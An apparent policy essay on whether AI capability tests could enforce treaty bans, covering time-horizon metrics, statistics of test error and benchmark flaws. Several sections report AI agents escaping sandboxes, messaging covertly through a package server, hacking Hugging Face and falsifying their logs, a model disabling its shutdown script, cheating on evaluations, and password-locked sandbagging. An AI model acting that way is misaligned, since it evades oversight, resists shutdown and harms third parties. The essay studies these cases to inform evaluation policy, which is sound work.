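METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current method. METR has over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a computer can mark. It pays people with about five years' experience to do most of them as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

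*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon.

For OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, *h* was 2 hours 17 minutes. tdko, a forum user, gives its horizon at 80 per cent reliability as 25 minutes. These two points fix the curve, from which the other rows of this table follow:

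| Success rate required | Longest task for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | Half a minute |

If a treaty banned models with a horizon above one hour, GPT-5 would be illegal if its horizon were measured at a 50 per cent success rate (2 hours 17 minutes) but legal at 80 per cent (25 minutes). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that horizons have lately doubled about every 129 days (95 per cent interval 104 to 158). At that rate, going from 25 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes takes a little over ten months.

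The right reliability standard depends on the danger. A model that can escape from a secure computer half the time, or even one time in ten, is alarming. An AI that runs a laboratory's experiments may need to be right far more often to be useful. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

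The term "time horizon" is also easy to misread. In January, METR (2026) stressed that it means the amount of human labour an AI can replace, not how long the AI can work independently. The AI usually finishes much faster than a person would. A ban on models that can "work alone for a day" would therefore rest on something METR doesn't measure, and it could cover an agent that spends a day failing at a ten-minute task.

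Nor does a two-hour horizon mean that a model can do anything a person can do in two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and no colleagues to consult. Epoch AI gave some of its own work to six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its capabilities index. None of them met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

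### The top of the ruler

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Even below 16 hours, the confidence intervals are wide. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so an inspector could not confidently say whether it exceeds an eight-hour limit. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered it to about 12 after correcting a statistical mistake, a change that would have made a banned model legal under a 13-hour limit.

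GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, produced a much stranger result. When METR (2026) tested it in June, it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software. On one task it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. The estimate of its 50 per cent horizon depends almost entirely on what one does about the cheating:

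| Treatment of cheating | Horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The longest of those times, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. If a treaty set its limit at 40 hours, Sol would be legal under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, and illegal under the other two. METR considers none of the three figures robust, so it relied on other benchmarks and the general trend to judge that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. That judgement may well be sound, but a government that disagreed with it would have no measurement to appeal to.

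METR's usual rule, under which a model loses points for breaking into the marking system, makes sense if the aim is to learn whether the model can do honest software work. Under a treaty, however, the lost points might keep the model below a legal limit, even though the treaty's drafters would find the break-in more worrying than the work itself.

Longer tasks would extend the range, but they are slow to make. If a task takes a person a month, METR has to find several people willing to spend a month on it. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in another METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. If the horizon doubles every 129 days, a new model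 would reach a limit set at twice the best current horizon in about four months.

### Copying itself and refusing to stop

RepliBench, which the AI Security Institute published in April 2025, tests four parts of self-replication: obtaining money and computers, getting the model's weights out of the developer's systems, setting up a copy elsewhere, and keeping that copy running. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. With ten attempts at each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, succeeded more than half the time in 15 families, but in only nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could rent cloud computers and steal poorly protected weights, but had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

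The institute concluded that none of the five was a credible threat, though they were improving quickly. In December 2025 it reported that the success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent.

A model with a 60 per cent chance of success at each of the four steps would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time, if the chances were independent. It could improve its odds by trying again after a failure, at least until someone noticed. An inspector could find the real figure by running the complete sequence on the open internet, but a successful test would release the kind of AI the treaty prohibits.

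A treaty would also have to specify whose security a model must defeat to be prohibited. An open-weight model can simply download its own weights from a public website. A ban on every model that can obtain its own weights and start them on a rented computer might therefore cover fairly ordinary open models and miss a stronger one that its developer guards well.

Resistance to shutdown is a different sort of trait because it takes hardly any skill. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, tested it by giving models a series of simple maths problems and warning them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When a sentence in the prompt explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it disabled the script in seven. Any model that can edit a file can do this, so the test measures what a model is inclined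 to do, and o3's inclination depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

Lawmakers could put the duty on the developer instead. Two members of the US House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news report, the act would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their models. An inspector could test this with a drill, but a successful drill would show only that the switch works on a model that isn't trying to resist it.

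### Can AI do AI research yet?

Developers test this ability mostly by giving models parts of the work to do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes five such tests. In one, the model looks for 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. In another, it has to speed up the training of a small language model on a single chip. The score is the share of the original training time it saves. The best human solution scores 72 per cent, which means training about 3.6 times as fast.

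Sol did better than its predecessor on both tests, but OpenAI still placed it below "High", the lower of its two danger ratings for self-improvement. Sol solved only some of the difficult bugs, and OpenAI points out that success with a small training run doesn't demonstrate the ability to design and manage one at the frontier. The company had just replaced some of its older self-improvement tests. Models were close to the maximum score on one of them, and another contained problems that nobody could have solved under the test conditions.

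Two recent studies tried to test whole research projects, and both found large gaps. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI evaluation in which models had to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one they had never seen. The human method lets an AI teach itself from its previous mistakes. Despite experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of that method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated the results.

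The second study, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, is a case study of two unpublished papers. For each paper, agents received the central question, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the paper's authors judged the result. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results.

These are better tests of research than bug-hunting is, because nobody tells the model in advance which path will work. But they are very small. Epoch AI used one discovery and the other study used two papers, so a model could fail because of an unlucky choice of topic. Each test also stops working once its method is public, because later models learn the method in training. This had already happened with two newer models that Epoch AI tried, which did better than the others but still didn't fully solve the task. A treaty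 inspectorate would therefore need a steady supply of important discoveries that researchers had agreed to keep secret.

A low score on a whole project also doesn't show that a model contributes little. If agents do all the engineering for a scientist who has good ideas, the scientist may be able to try several times as many ideas. This could speed up AI development considerably without any model passing either test.

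### What would a ban on recursive self-improvement measure?

Recursive self-improvement has no agreed definition, and existing definitions measure different things. Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, a model reaches "Critical" for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's framework has one threshold for AI that substantially accelerates progress and another for AI that could replace a whole team of its AI researchers at similar cost.

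A lawmaker could therefore ask how able the model is, how fast the laboratory is improving, or how much of the work people still do. In late 2026 the answers don't agree:

| Quantity | Recent evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The model's ability | 15 per cent of a human method's gain; two research projects rejected | Not there yet |
| The laboratory's rate of progress | No significant speed-up at Google DeepMind; roughly a doubling at Anthropic on well-specified tasks, by METR's estimate | Depends on the laboratory |
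| The human share of the work | AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes need a person to steer or contribute | Depends on what one counts |

Google DeepMind's statements show how easily a legal dispute could arise. In October 2026 it reported that its internal capability index was rising at a steady rate, and it credited an unusually good result for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organizational investment. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Argon's model card lists both self-improvement thresholds as not reached. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

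Both statements can be true, because AI may do much of the work while only keeping progress on its previous trend as the remaining problems get harder. Kavukcuoglu was also using the term loosely, to mean AI that helps build its successors, which is a much weaker condition than AI that builds them alone. But if a ban didn't define the term, the company could cite the October report in its defence, and a regulator could treat the November interview as an admission that it had broken the ban.

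The rate of progress is a poor target for regulation, although it is the measure closest to what people fear, which is that AI will improve too fast for anyone to keep it under control. A laboratory that doubles its computing power may speed up without any help from AI, and the acceleration shows in the data only after several models have come out. Competing laboratories would also have to agree on a unit of progress, which raises all the problems of a single capability score.

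The human share can be checked sooner, if inspectors are allowed to see the laboratory's records. Epoch AI has started by listing more than sixty research tasks in six categories and rating each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The ratings are its own judgement, and combining them into a total would require deciding how much weight each task gets, such as fixing a bug compared with having a good idea. The choice of measure can change the result. According to Google DeepMind's figures, AI writes most of the lines of code, but nearly nine out of ten changes still need a person's attention.

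The last part of the human share also matters far more than the first. Suppose that the steps of a research project follow one another, and that AI makes every step it takes over instantaneous. If people still do a fraction *s* of the original work, the project runs 1/*s* times as fast:

| Work still done by people | Speed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
| 5% | 20 times |
| 1% | 100 times |

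Real laboratories would be slower, because experiments take time and chips. Still, a treaty that required people to do a tenth of the work would permit something quite different from one that required a twentieth, and no current method of counting could tell which share people had done in a given laboratory. A treaty could more easily require human approval at particular points, such as before an AI starts a large training run. Inspectors could check for signatures, but they couldn't tell from a signature whether the person had understood what they were approving.

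### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated computers and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot". The incident is the best evidence so far of what autonomous AI does outside a test. Axios reported that Sanders referred to it when he announced his bill.

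The agents were working on ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark that includes impossible tasks, and had to retrieve a hidden "flag" to prove each success. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet, but they could all fetch software packages from the same internal server. They found they could leave messages there for other agents and make the server pass their requests on to the internet.

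METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks, while the investigators think they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had the right flag but joined the attack because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got it.

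Along the way they used previously unknown flaws, collected passwords and gained administrator-level control of several Hugging Face clusters. Some recognized that this was outside their task and carried on. They also studied how to falsify the records of their own actions, and did so in small ways in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators assessed. These actions include a fair amount of what the lawyer Katalina Hernandez wanted an AGI ban to name, including deception and acquiring resources. The investigators had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, so their figures are approximate.

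### Had the tests predicted it?

Some warnings came early, but the official ratings gave little sign of what was about to happen.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | METR publishes its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol; the same day, agents gain administrator access to the package server |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board after OpenAI rebuilds the server |
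| 9 July | OpenAI publishes Sol's safety report |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |

The safety report rated Sol below Critical for hacking because Sol could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. The break-in doesn't strictly refute that rating, because an internal research model did most of the hacking and nobody had certified Hugging Face's systems as hardened. But a treaty that relied on the rating would have allowed the tests.

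Tests of how Sol behaved came much closer. METR had found the record rate of cheating. The AI Security Institute saw attempted cheating in 12 per cent of samples in its hacking tests. On one impossible task, Sol ran code on an outside service, using credentials it had come across, and set off a security alert. The later incident was similar, but on a larger scale. OpenAI published the finding in the safety report two days before the break-in. METR had been somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would catch anything worse.

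The miss happened partly because evaluators were examining the wrong thing. The internal model was never meant for release, so no public safety report covered it, and a treaty that tested models only before release would have missed it too. The evaluators also tested agents one at a time, while the agents at Hugging Face achieved together what none could have done alone. Later agents could also use what earlier ones left behind. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in a separate test, another internal model found a signing key from previous agents' activity and used it to make itself a new administrator credential.

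Another pre-release OpenAI model left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI described pausing that model the day before it admitted its part in the break-in (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)).

OpenAI has since used the incident to build a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorized target. Sol, tested without the public version's safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time. OpenAI reports that Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. Yet OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking and gave Sol a lower rating. A treaty that banned dangerous ability would therefore prohibit Astra and allow Sol, while one that banned models for exceeding their instructions would do the opposite.

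## How often would a line misclassify a model, and can anyone know?

If two bans classify Astra and Sol differently, at least one is wrong, but a single disagreement doesn't show how often a test goes wrong, which depends on two error rates.

A test's sensitivity is the share of dangerous models it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe models it clears. A test that flags everything has perfect sensitivity and no specificity, so neither figure means much alone.

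Suppose inspectors test 100 models, of which five are dangerous, and their test has 80 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity. (The numbers are invented.) The test catches four dangerous models and misses one. It also flags a tenth of the 95 safe models, which is nine or ten. Only about 30 per cent of the flagged models are therefore dangerous, although the test classifies nearly 90 per cent of all models correctly.

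The result depends heavily on how common dangerous models are. The same imaginary test gives:

| Dangerous models in 100 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 9.9 | 7% |
| 5 | 4 | 9.5 | 30% |
| 30 | 24 | 7 | 77% |

If the treaty succeeds in deterring developers from building dangerous models, a larger share of the inspectorate's accusations will be false, and it will look increasingly like a nuisance.

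Inspectors could give the flagged models a second test. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, about 77 per cent of the models flagged twice would be dangerous. But the two tests together would miss almost two of the five dangerous models instead of one. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad it is to miss a dangerous model compared with flagging a safe one.

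### How likely must the danger be?

Let *p* be the probability that a particular model is dangerous, c_FP the cost of banning a safe model (a false positive), and c_FN the cost of allowing a dangerous one (a false negative). A ban is a mistake only if the model is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × c_FP. The expected cost of allowing the model is *p* × c_FN. Banning is the cheaper choice when

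(1 − *p*) × c_FP < *p* × c_FN

which rearranges to

*p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a state thinks that allowing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as banning a safe one, it should ban any model with more than a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, since 1/(1 + 99) is 1 per cent. Most of the models it bans near that line will be safe, and the state can know this and still act sensibly. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

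Doctors use the same rule in reverse, to infer from a patient's choices how much worse the patient considers one error than another. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 per cent. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The paper also compares every test with treating everyone and with treating no one, two policies that need no test.

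That comparison is revealing for AI. In the example with five dangerous models, a flagged model has a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous and a cleared one about 1.2 per cent. States that accept these figures could still act on them very differently:

| How many times worse a miss is than a mistaken ban | Line | Flagged model | Cleared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Allow | Allow |
| 4 | 20% | Ban | Allow |
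| 19 | 5% | Ban | Allow |
| 99 | 1% | Ban | Ban |

The states in the top and bottom rows would make the same decision whatever the test result. The test is useful only to states that think a miss is between about 2.4 and 86 times as bad as a mistaken ban. If sensitivity and specificity were both 99 per cent, that range would widen to about 0.2 to 1,900.

People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone would probably put the ratio far above 1,900. For them, passing even an excellent test would not justify allowing a model unless dangerous models were extremely rare, which helps explain why Scher and colleagues rely on a low compute limit. But even they need a finite ratio. If they treated a miss as infinitely bad, the line would be at zero, and the rule would ban everything with any chance of being dangerous, perhaps including a chess program.

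States also have selfish reasons to draw the line in different places. A country with a leading AI company would bear much of the loss from a mistaken ban, while a country without one would bear little of it but would be fully exposed to the harm from a catastrophe. Better tests would not remove this disagreement, but a common method of counting losses might narrow it, since Elkan warns that people often measure them against inconsistent baselines. If a mistaken ban delays a new medicine by two years, the loss is two years of the medicine's benefits, not its whole value.

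### What do fifty clean runs prove?

An inspector who wants to clear a model has to rely on its failures. Suppose a model has a chance *q* of doing something dangerous in each run of a test, and the runs are independent. The chance that it does nothing dangerous in *n* runs is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest value of *q* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, known as the upper 95 per cent bound. It comes to about

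3/*n*

Fifty clean runs are therefore still consistent with a 6 per cent chance of danger per run. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent takes 300 clean runs, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000. The shortcut is less accurate for very small numbers of runs, so the exact formula is better there. METR makes six attempts at each task, and by the exact formula, six failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 39 per cent. By the same method, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy imply a success rate of at least 78 per cent under the test's conditions.

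*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that large-scale use can turn unlikely events into "eventual certainties". Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has a 1 in 400 chance of trying to break out of its test environment. A test of 50 runs would miss this 88 per cent of the time. But among 1,200 agents, roughly the number that exchanged messages before the Hugging Face break-in, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one would try.

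A treaty organization could afford 3,000 attempts at Zero Energy, which would cost about $500,000 at Astra's median cost of $168 each. However, they would all be attempts at the same network. If that network lacked the kind of flaw that a model is good at exploiting, the model could fail 3,000 times and still succeed against the next company it attacked.

Real runs are not independent because they share tasks, tools, prompts and software, so whatever makes one fail tends to make the others fail too. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Repeating the same questions gives a more precise estimate of accuracy on that set, but does much less to improve the estimate for the wider population, which is what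 an inspector usually cares about.

Statisticians allow for this by working out how many independent runs the real ones are worth. If inspectors do *n* runs in total, with *k* runs of each task, and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same task, the effective number is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Ten runs of each of five tasks make 50 runs. With an invented correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, they give about as much information as nine independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 6 per cent to about 28 per cent. The true correlation varies from test to test. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, describes two sets of reasoning tasks on which models averaged about 83 per cent, but their answers to the same question were more consistent in one set than in the other. If every run is clean, the results don't vary,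 so inspectors can't estimate the correlation from them and have to use a figure from other tests.

A test that finds no harmful answers also supports conclusions only about the conditions tested. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues repeatedly gave one model the same prompt at two settings of "temperature", which controls how random the output is. They found no harmful answers at the lower temperature and four at the higher one. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) likewise found that estimates of how often models show a rare, severe behaviour depend substantially on assumptions about which prompts people will send.

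Nazeri and colleagues propose a way to find rare harmful answers without waiting for them to appear by chance. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each of its tokens. For a given prompt, their algorithm steers the search towards harmful answers and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The total is a guaranteed minimum for the chance of a harmful answer to that prompt, provided that the method for recognizing harmful answers is reliable. An inspector could use this minimum to show that a model breaks a rule, but not that it complies, because the search may have missed other harmful answers.

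### The errors that researchers have measured

Run-to-run variation is the easiest error to measure, because it only requires repeating the test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at 500 software problems, running the whole set ten times for each configuration. Under identical settings, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent averaged 23.9 per cent but scored anywhere from 21.4 to 26.4, so whether a ban on scores above 25 per cent covered it could depend on which run the inspector saw. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, did not eliminate the variation.

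A stable average can hide much larger swings on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) tested one agent five times and found that its overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point on a scale of 100. Yet the agent passed 16 of the 32 items in some runs and failed them in others. Such inconsistency is tolerable in a general-ability score but a bigger problem for a ban on a particular ability, where the verdict may depend on a single item.

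Repeating a test does not correct errors in its answer key. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from experts in theoretical physics and gave them to five AI agents. They first thought that GPT-6 Astra had got several wrong, but when they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Astra's answers were right in all of those cases, and its final score with web access was 49 out of 50. Chandra and colleagues warn that they ran the full evaluation only once per agent, so the scores include some luck.

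Older physics benchmarks have worse problems. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. On three of the benchmarks, 148 of the 152 supposed errors came from flaws in the question, the answer key or the grading. One grading program gave a model no marks for the answer *P*/(3√6) because the key listed √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity.

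On CritPt, another of the benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 32 per cent on 70 problems under one evaluator's procedure. Ansari and colleagues used their own procedure on 56 of those problems and got about 83 per cent, before repairing any questions. The 14 omitted problems can't account for most of the gap. If a treaty banned models that score above 50 per cent, two competent groups of evaluators would disagree about whether Sol was legal.

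The mistakes found in these physics tests mostly make models look weaker than they are, which under a treaty would mean false negatives. That may be partly because people check failures more carefully. On four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues examined only questions that Sol had failed on every attempt, so they could not find wrong answers that the graders had accepted. An inspectorate should have experts check a random sample of both passes and failures.

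AI can help with the checking, but it makes mistakes too. On a set of difficult images, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that AI judges missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found. Researchers can correct for such mistakes if they know how common they are. *SALUS* (2026) used AI agents to look for faulty items in tests of database queries, and had people check random samples of 200 items to measure the agents' own error rates. It then applied the formula

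true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

where the false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. The corrected estimates were that about 37 per cent of the items in one test and 27 per cent in another were faulty.

An inspectorate would want to do the same for dangerous models. In the example with 100 models, the test flags 13.5 per cent of them, and the formula correctly gives (0.135 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 5 per cent. But if the specificity were 86.5 per cent rather than 90, the same flags would be consistent with no models being dangerous. The estimate therefore depends on knowing the error rates, and *SALUS* could measure them because people can tell whether a database query is right.

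### No confirmed case

To estimate a test's sensitivity to catastrophic danger, evaluators need to count how many models it flags in a group already known to be dangerous. Seismologists had some explosions of known yield to work from, but nobody has confirmed that any AI model could cause the catastrophe a treaty is meant to prevent. No laboratory or government could therefore supply a real figure to replace the 80 per cent in the example.

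Specificity seems easier to estimate only for old public models such as GPT-4, which a test would presumably be wrong to flag. Those models are easy to clear, and a test that clears them reliably may still raise many false alarms about more capable ones. *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations measure, makes the same point about medical diagnosis, which has to work "in the population where it will actually be deployed". For a treaty, that population consists of new models close to the line.

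The evidence on narrower properties is also weak. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might help an AI escape human control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold in real use. They left out another standard check, whether a test agrees with a trusted measure of the same property, because "no established gold-standard measures" exist.

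None of the studies was good enough to support a firm finding that a property was present. One supported a firm finding against situational awareness, which is a model's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances. The overall verdict on that property depends on how strictly the reviewers scored. It was "weakly implausible" under their normal scoring, "highly implausible" under stricter scoring, and could become "weakly plausible" under more generous scoring. On autonomous replication, the two available studies gave opposing evidence.

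The lead authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, so they had no obvious motive to play down the evidence. Their review covers models only up to mid-2025, and some of its conclusions might change if it included the Hugging Face break-in. But Uuk and colleagues also point out that a fully realistic test for the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly, and newer models won't change that.

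Sensitivity isn't a single number, either, because a test is more likely to catch a model that is far over the line than one that has only just crossed it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model this by treating the worst thing that evaluators see a model do as a minimum estimate of how dangerous it is. In the simplest version, the tests are equally good at every level of danger, and the chance of detecting that a model has crossed a line is

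1 − *e*^(−*kd*)

where *d* is the distance past the line and *k* is the quality of the tests. If *d* is in years of AI progress and *k* is 1 (another invented number), the tests catch 8 per cent of models that are a month past the line, 63 per cent of those a year past it, and 95 per cent of those three years past it. Models that have just crossed the line are the ones an inspectorate is likely to meet first, and this is a good argument for putting the legal line some distance before the danger. How much distance is enough depends on *k*, and Bova and colleagues admit that measuring the quality of real tests will usually be difficult.

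Evaluators can partly answer this by making test cases whose answers they already know. They could train a small model to have a particular harmful skill, mix it in with ordinary models, and count how often inspectors who don't know which is which find it, and how often they flag an ordinary model by mistake. This test would not show how often inspectors would notice a skill that nobody had thought to plant, or whether a model with the planted skill could cause a catastrophe.

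## Could developers, states or the models themselves distort the result?

The error rates so far apply to tests that nobody is trying to influence. Under a treaty, a verdict could deprive a developer of a product worth billions and a government of its lead over a rival, so both would have reasons to influence it. A model may also behave differently once it detects that it is being tested.

### Developers and Goodhart's law

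Goodhart's law is the general rule that a measure stops measuring well when it becomes a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tended to break down once officials relied on them to control the economy. Katalina Hernandez expects this to happen to AI bans. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, she predicts that if lawmakers settle for compute caps because compute is the easiest thing to measure, companies' lawyers will identify the grey areas and advise on ways around the ban.

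Experience with today's benchmarks shows how easily scores can move. Developers now mostly want high scores because these attract customers, but a treaty would often reverse that incentive. A developer near the limit of a ban on capable models, for example, would want low scores.

SWE-bench Verified is a good example of a test that lost its usefulness. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model gets the description and the code, and passes if its fix satisfies a set of hidden tests. OpenAI released it in 2024 after engineers had screened 1,699 candidate problems, with three reviewing each one, and its scores became standard in announcements of new models. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the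 reasons.

One reason was contamination, meaning that test material had got into models' training data. The problems and their solutions were public. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem text word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those 31 account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the 6.0 points by which the best published score had risen in the previous six months. Leaks could therefore have been large enough to cause that rise, though this doesn't prove that they did.

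The hidden tests were also faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16 per cent of the full test. Most of the flawed problems had tests that required one particular way of writing the fix, or checked for features that were not in the description. Epoch AI, which runs the test independently, also labels it as flawed in its *SWE-bench Verified*.

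Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is, and faulty tests make it look less capable. If a treaty had banned models that score above 80 per cent, a developer close to the limit would have removed the test material from its training data and kept quiet about the faulty tests. OpenAI could drop the benchmark on its own, but treaty parties would have to agree on a replacement, and any party whose models benefited from the faults could delay the agreement.

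A developer could also train a model to fail an evaluation. In 2024, researchers led by Teun van der Weij trained models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge unless the user entered a password. Without the password, the models also did badly on a test that the researchers had not used in training, so keeping the test questions secret would not have revealed the hidden knowledge.

### Choosing the conditions

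A model's instructions can change its score considerably. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. With ordinary instructions, the average model passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheats such as looking up a published solution. A treaty banning models that pass more than 30 per cent would cover the average model only if cheated passes counted. When the instructions forbade cheating and threatened automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, although four models cheated more.

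A vague instruction can also cause the violation a test is meant to detect. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) describes a chess test meant to measure a model's own ability. GPT-6 Astra used a chess program in all 20 attempts. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out outside help, and Astra did not use the program in any of five attempts. Five attempts are very few, and by the exact formula the true rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, but the change is too large to be luck. A developer who wanted a low chess score would ask for the stricter wording, and an inspector interested in what the model could do with tools would object.

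### Dividing work to stay under a compute line

A developer can divide training over time, between places or between models, and a treaty needs a different rule for each.

Suppose a treaty limits each training run to 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer could do ten runs of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, each starting from the weights the previous one produced, and use nine times the limit without any run exceeding it. A rule that adds up all the training behind a model, as the European Union's does, closes this gap.

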